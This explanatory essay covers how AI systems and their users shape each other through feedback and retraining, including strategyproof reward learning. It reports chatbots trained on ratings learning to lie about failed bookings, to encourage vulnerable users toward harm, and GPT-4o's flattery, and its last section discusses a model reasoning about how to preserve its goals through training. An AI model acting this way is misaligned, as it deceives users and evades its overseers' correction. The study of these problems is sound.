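A recommender that adds up clicks as they happen resembles the second column. Its objective rewards converting Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare standard chatbot training to the last column, because people judge a reply after reading it. A reply that persuades them to approve of it then counts as good, so training rewards the chatbot for influencing them even if it plans only one step ahead.

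Relying on people's original judgement also has drawbacks. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fitted the reward model, the system will keep him one, and will push him back towards those beliefs if he changes his mind. Refitting the reward model may not help, because Bob will still ask for conspiracy theories. His answers then confirm the policy that shaped them, so the policy is performatively stable whether or not it is good for him.

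A short planning horizon removes the reason to convert Bob in the second column, but it can cause other harm. A system that considers only the next click will use clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less. Planning further ahead can let the system learn to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and found problems with all of them. Some reward the system for unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The problem is hard partly because some influence is welcome. A good teacher or therapist also changes what people want, and the table would look the same if the system had introduced Bob to something he was later rightly glad to have found.

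When a chatbot changes what its users approve of, it also changes the standard by which its developer judges it. Even a performatively optimal policy might score well by making people easy to please. Pricing doesn't have this problem, because the seller's goal is revenue, and customers who learn to wait don't change that goal.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the loop with simulated users. A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot directly on these ratings, without fitting a reward model to comparisons, then collected ratings of the new version and repeated the process.

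The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one task, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another task, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users approved.

The chatbot also learned to single out vulnerable users, even when they made up only 2% of the total. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 5% approve of harmful encouragement, while 30% of vulnerable users approve of honest advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement. If the chatbot switched from giving everyone honest advice to giving the vulnerable 2% harmful encouragement, average approval would rise only from 79% to 80.2%.

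| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 6.7% |
| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 80.2% |

The targeted policy raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points, but training favours it as long as the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot background information about each user's character. They point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its replies, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share.

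Two attempts to prevent this worked only partly. Adding examples from safety datasets, even as up to 75% of the training data, made little difference to the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. The second attempt used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

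The simulated users followed fixed rules, so most of these tasks show a chatbot exploiting weaknesses that people already have rather than changing what they want. In the task that came closest to changing what users want, the chatbot's advice affected whether they tried something harmful, and those who enjoyed it then gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They also used small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show how quickly a current chatbot would learn the same behaviour from real people.

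### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

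OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop it. A small group of users tried the new version, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. A test that relies on user ratings is unlikely to expose a model that has learned to get high ratings by flattering users. Similarly, the spiralling airline finds no error when it compares its forecasts with its sales.

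The test may also have been too short. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People who enjoy flattery at first may later grow tired of it, or come to expect it. In the pricing example where expectations change slowly, raising the price looked profitable for four seasons before it began to lose money. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the episode can't show which way users' judgement would have moved.

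### Raters who want to steer the result

A rater can also give false answers to change what the developer builds. Williams and colleagues briefly note that some users might give feedback strategically to encourage harmful behaviour. Others could give false feedback for harmless reasons, such as wanting longer replies or a different political tone.

Suppose honest raters prefer a short reply to a long one 60% of the time, but a group of campaigners always picks the long one. If the campaigners make a quarter of the comparisons, the short reply wins only 45% of the time, and the reward model scores the long one higher. The campaigners need just over a sixth of the comparisons to reverse the result. If honest raters preferred the short reply 90% of the time, the campaigners would need about 44%. Campaigners can therefore reverse results most easily on questions that already divide honest raters.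 A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score may then use the winning style in every reply, even if that style won by a narrow majority.

A company that turns down a good hotel rate to mislead the hotel gives up a room it wanted, but a rater who deliberately clicks the wrong button loses nothing. Even a small lasting benefit therefore makes lying worthwhile for the rater.

Haupt and colleagues nevertheless suggest that platforms can trust explicit ratings more than viewing records, because people can rate a video without giving up watching it. This is reasonable when users and the platform want the same thing and users expect the platform to take ratings literally. It is much less convincing when raters disagree about what the system should do, because they can lie without losing anything by it.

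Most people have little reason to rate replies strategically, because one person's ratings hardly affect a model that hundreds of millions of others use, just as one holidaymaker hardly affects an airline's forecast. A paid rater who judges thousands of comparisons has more influence, as does a group that coordinates its answers. Personalization also gives each user more influence over the replies they receive. Williams and colleagues suggest that people could use a chatbot's memory of past conversations to train it, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully towards them alone. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally has this effect.

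### Which links researchers have observed

The evidence from deployed systems is best for the later steps of the loop, from ratings to the next policy.

| Link | Evidence from deployed systems | Evidence from experiments and models |
|---|---|---|
| People change what they reveal | Users' own accounts, in surveys by Cen and colleagues and Haupt and colleagues | The music player experiment and the model of minority users |
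| The system changes what people want | OpenAI's general remark that people's use of ChatGPT changes over time | The example of Bob and related models |
| Raters lie to steer training | None in the works described here | A threat that Williams and colleagues mention but did not test |
| Ratings change the next policy | The GPT-4o update, in which ratings were one of several changes | Repeated training on simulated users |
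| People adapt to the retrained policy, and their new ratings train another | None in the works described here | Theory of repeated retraining |

A developer could gather some of the missing evidence on how a chatbot affects its users' choices by keeping a random group of users on an older chatbot for several months while others use a new one. Both groups would then compare the same pairs of replies. If 75% of the first group but only 50% of the second picked reply A from one pair, the new chatbot must have changed either what people want or how they answer.

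The developer could separate these two explanations by telling half of each group that their answers will not affect the chatbot they use. If the difference between the old and new chatbots' users disappeared among people who believed this, users had probably been adjusting their answers to influence the chatbot. If it remained, their judgement had probably changed, and the developer would still need some standard other than their approval to tell whether it had improved.

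## Which remedies carry over from pricing to reward models

An AI developer whose users adapt has roughly the same options as a seller whose customers wait. It can predict their reactions, run experiments, make promises, or reduce what people gain by misleading it. Most of these methods carry over in some form. The main obstacle is that a seller can check each method against its revenue, while a developer can often check only against people's approval, which its own system may have changed.

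### Predicting the response

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a machine-learning model, repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) pointed out that each adjustment affects the loss in two ways, by changing how well the model fits today's data and by changing the data people will produce next. Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect.

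In the earlier price example, demand is m − p, and m falls as the deployed price rises. At the stable price of 40, raising the price by 1 would barely change revenue if m stayed fixed. But it would also lower m by 0.5, which would reduce revenue by about 20. The seller should therefore cut the price to 33.3, where the two effects cancel out.

The developer estimates how people respond by comparing past deployments. In the example, m was 75 when the seller charged 50 in the first season, and 81.25 when the seller charged 37.5 in the second. Dividing the change in m by the change in price gives the true response of −0.5, so two seasons are enough to work out the best price. The estimate becomes much less reliable as retraining converges, because the price changes less each season. The prices in the third and fourth seasons differ by only 0.8, so an error of 1 in one season's m would throw off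 the estimated response by about 1.3, compared with 0.08 for the same error in the first two seasons.

Izzo and colleagues simulated a shop with five goods whose average demand fell in a straight line as prices rose. Full retraining kept every price at the maximum, and retraining in small steps settled on prices that earned less than the best ones. Their method began with the same small steps, then reversed direction once it had enough deployments to estimate how demand responded to prices.

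*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposed gathering this information deliberately. The developer deploys a series of randomly chosen models, records the data each one produces, and fits a straight line relating the data to the model. The developer can then calculate the best model without further deployments. In a simulation of loan applicants who alter their data, this method needed a few thousand samples, while a general trial-and-error search had not finished after a million.

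Miller and colleagues also proved that retraining can converge to the worst possible model. To adapt their example, suppose a music app plays an amount θ of unfamiliar music, listeners' taste for it becomes 1.5θ, and the app's reward is θ times their taste, minus θ². If θ is 1, the reward is 0.5. Each retraining treats the current taste as fixed, so θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually toward zero. At zero the app earns no reward, and any other amount would earn more.

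These methods work best for models with few parameters. Izzo and colleagues' method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. A developer that updates its model every three days makes about 120 deployments a year, which is enough for a simple pricing rule but not for a chatbot with billions of parameters. For a chatbot, the developer could model only how people respond to a few broad features, such as reply length. Both methods also assume that the developer knows the general form of people's response.

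Researchers have relaxed some of the other assumptions. Izzo, Ying and Zou extended their method to people who take time to adapt in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021). Chen and Huang showed that, for policies that make a series of decisions, their search still gets fairly close to the best policy when the bonus for varied actions is too weak for their main guarantee to hold. But the possible shortfall grows with the number of states, and a chatbot has a different state for every possible conversation.

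### When approval is the wrong target

Predicting people's response perfectly may not help a developer that has the wrong goal. Suppose a chatbot's agreeableness is f on some scale, and people who have used it for months prefer a level of 0.2 + 0.5f. A developer that starts at zero and follows its users' ratings will move to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and eventually settle at 0.4, where users get exactly the level they prefer. If the developer measures success by their approval, 0.4 is performatively optimal as well as stable, although it is twice what people wanted before the chatbot influenced them.

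In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues suggest another use for predictions of people's responses, which is to limit how far a system changes their preferences. They train a model on past records to infer each user's preferences from what the user chose and what else was on offer. To test a new recommender before releasing it, they simulate its next list of items, the user's choice and the user's new preferences, then repeat.

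They compare the predicted preferences with ones that they consider safe, such as those the user would develop if the recommender chose items at random. The distance between the two is

D = Σₜ E[value of item t under the new preferences − its value under the safe ones],

where the sum covers the items that the user chooses.

For example, suppose recommender A leads someone to value ten angry political videos at 0.9 each, but they would have valued them at 0.3 each after a random feed. A's engagement is 9, and its D is 6. Recommender B offers ten cooking videos that the person would value at 0.7 each either way, so its engagement is 7, and its D is zero. A developer that subtracts w × D from engagement will prefer B if w is more than a third.

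In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than one that considered only the next choice. The second recommender scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty on preference shifts, so a short planning horizon reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A similar penalty would work on the agreeable chatbot. If the developer gives equal weight to the squared distances from users' current preference and from the original 0.2, the best level is 0.24.

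The penalty can't distinguish a good teacher's influence from harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation and treat any large departure from the safe preferences as a reason to investigate. They also assume a known rule linking people's preferences to their choices. Someone who avoids cat videos to keep them out of their feed breaks that rule, so the model would wrongly infer that they dislike cats.

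### Experimenting with several policies

A large online service can gather data on people's responses faster than a shop that charges everyone the same price, because it can give different versions to randomly chosen groups at the same time. Suppose the developer keeps one group on a chatbot with an agreeableness of 0 and another on one with an agreeableness of 1. After several months, the groups prefer levels of 0.2 and 0.7. If the response is linear, the developer can predict that retraining would settle at 0.4 without actually retraining. If the second group preferred 1.1 instead, retraining would settle at 2, ten times the level that new users want.

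The groups don't have to be very large. If 10,000 people in each group judge the same pair of replies once, and about 75% of each group choose the same reply, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 1.2 percentage points. A service with hundreds of millions of users could easily form groups of this size.

Keeping the groups separate for long enough is harder. People may use other chatbots, or pick up new expectations from friends who have the newer version. Users who know they will soon get a different version may also change their behaviour in advance, like customers who wait for the cheaper half of a price test. These effects can make the measured response differ from the response to a full release.

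Some experiments that are acceptable in pricing would be reckless with a chatbot. A shop can charge a random price for a week without doing much harm. A developer shouldn't release Miller and colleagues' randomly chosen models to people who may ask for medical advice, or keep vulnerable users on a version it suspects is harming them. It can vary harmless features such as response length, but it may not be able to ethically test the responses it most needs to understand.

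### Promising how feedback will be used

A seller can discourage waiting by promising not to cut its price. A developer can similarly promise to limit how it uses people's feedback. For example, the viewer who avoided clicking on a cat video would have clicked if the platform had credibly promised that the click would affect their feed for only four periods.

Customers can see whether a shop has kept its price, but users can't see what a company does with their clicks. An outside auditor could check this. A private viewing mode is easier to understand, but users still have to trust that it works.

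The developer must also keep to its decision even though each new set of ratings will seem to justify a change. If it keeps the chatbot's agreeableness at 0.2, regular users will come to prefer 0.3. The seller charging the optimal price of 33.3 is also tempted to change it, but can see from its long-run revenue why it shouldn't. The developer needs some other reason to believe that 0.2 is better for people.

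Announcements can also backfire. Aflaki and colleagues found that announcing future prices can make it easier for customers to be strategic. If a developer explains exactly which ratings count, honest users can teach the system better, but campaigners also learn which ratings to target. A promise to limit the effect of each person's feedback avoids much of this problem because it gives campaigners little to exploit.

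### Giving each person less influence

Some pricing algorithms set each buyer's price using only other buyers' bids, so that nobody can lower their own price by lying. A developer could base each person's chatbot replies only on other people's ratings. This would stop someone from using a chatbot's memory to train it to behave harmfully towards them alone. But it would also remove useful personalization, such as a music listener's ability to get more punk recommendations. People may also give less feedback if they get nothing in return. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, participants who expected personal recommendations rated more songs.

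Separating people's ratings from their own treatment does not deter a rater who wants to change how the chatbot treats everyone, but capping each person's influence can help. Suppose 1,000 campaigners for long replies make 100 comparisons each, and 30,000 ordinary raters make ten each. The campaigners supply a quarter of the comparisons, which is enough to overturn a 60% majority for short replies among ordinary raters. If the developer counts at most ten comparisons per person, the campaigners' share drops to about 3%, and short replies win 58% of the counted comparisons. The cap fails if the campaigners can create enough fake accounts.

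Developers can't easily copy the penalties that protect sellers from dishonest buyers, because a rater who lies gives up nothing. A music app could penalize false ratings by sometimes playing songs the listener has rated highly. A listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated might then have to hear it again.

### Raters who want different things

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people to a good outcome even when each pursues their own interests. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to raters who each want the finished system to suit them. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by answering falsely, whatever the other raters do.

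They showed that existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, a method picks the reply with the highest total value to two raters. For instance, suppose rater 1 cares only about technical detail and rater 2 only about plain wording. Reply A has some of each, while reply B has more detail but no plain wording.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
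|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that rater 1 reports by pretending to dislike plain wording | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The false report changes the winner from A to B, which rater 1 prefers.

Raters who only compare replies can also exaggerate, by picking the reply they prefer more consistently than their real preference justifies. Under the standard model, someone who values one reply by 1 more than another should pick it about 73% of the time. If they pick it 95% of the time, the reward model will estimate the difference at about 3.

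One strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. Suppose 100 raters each gain 1 from reply A, while a strategic rater gains only 0.01 from reply B. Reply B has a feature nobody cares about, such as a decorative border. If the strategic rater's feedback leads the algorithm to estimate that the border is worth more than 100 to them, it will choose B. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof relies on this kind of exaggeration, so limiting how strong a preference any one rater can express would make the attack much harder.

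Making a method fully strategyproof greatly reduces the benefit it can guarantee. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, any strategyproof voting rule that doesn't involve chance must always follow one particular voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this theorem, and a later version for rules that do involve chance, to show that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit to k raters, however much data it has.

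Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise reply at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a method that follows any single rater picks a reply worth only about 1.

That limit applies when any pattern of preferences is possible, and honesty is easier to achieve in simpler cases. Suppose three raters want replies of 100, 200 and 600 words. If the developer uses the average, 300, the third rater can raise it to 600 by claiming to want 1,500. If the developer uses the median, 200, that rater gains nothing by claiming a higher number.

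Kleine Buening and colleagues extended this idea to many features at once. Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

- It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight that rater gives to each feature.
- It works out the median weight for each feature, considering all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the raters' choices.
- It picks the policy that scores best under the least favourable of those medians.

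They assume that the system can vary each feature independently. If the estimates are accurate, the best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Each rater in effect votes for or against each feature, so exaggerating a preference achieves nothing.

Real estimates contain errors, so raters can still gain a little by lying. Suppose there are d features and each rater makes n comparisons. The most that a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the range of policies that a lie might lead to. The developer can arrange this, because it chooses which replies to compare. The policy's average benefit to the raters falls short of the best possible by at most about

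√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, slowly growing factors and a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best policy. With ten features and 100 raters who each make a million comparisons, both terms are about 0.32. If they make only 1,000 comparisons each, the second term rises to 10, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The algorithm may do much better in practice.

The first term shrinks with more raters only if the median weight approaches the average, which doesn't happen when opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1, and 40% give it −5. The average is −1.4, but the median is 1 however many raters there are, so the algorithm would include a feature that does more harm than good. Using the median protects against raters who exaggerate, but it also ignores a minority whose strong feelings are honest.

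Other researchers have designed payments that make honest answers worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. Neither approach helps if the chatbot has already changed what raters honestly want.

### Users who anticipate the system

Some pricing methods, such as hiding flight times and offering unpredictable discounts, work by making it harder for customers to plan. A developer that wants to help its users should usually make planning easier for them.

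Suppose a chatbot praises 90% of good essays and 60% of bad ones, and half of all essays are good. A student who takes the praise at face value will believe their essay is good, but one who knows these rates will work out that praise raises the chance only from 50% to 60%, and may ask a teacher. The second student is better off, and a developer that cares about students has no reason to regret that.

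Users who understand a system may distort its records, as the viewer who avoided cat videos did, but the developer can adjust the system to generalize less from each click. A company is more like a seller when its income depends on the time people spend with its product. Such a company may profit from users who can't foresee how the product will affect them.

### Models that anticipate their own training

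The system in training may also anticipate how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found signs of this in GLM-5.3, a large language model. In its written reasoning during standard tests, the model occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models, even though the tests did not mention training. It sometimes reasoned, for example, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers intended, but a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so preserve them. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward during training, and they urge developers who find it to say so publicly.

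Such a model resembles the company that misled the hotel, but results about repeated games apply only if the model has lasting goals and can predict how training will affect them. Its predictions may be poor. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. The pricing results also assume that a buyer loses something by lying, whereas a model that behaves well to avoid being changed may lose no reward, so longer tests would not necessarily discourage it. Training can also change a model's goals, while a seller's prices change only what a buyer gains. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) instead sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which matters whether or not the model plans ahead.
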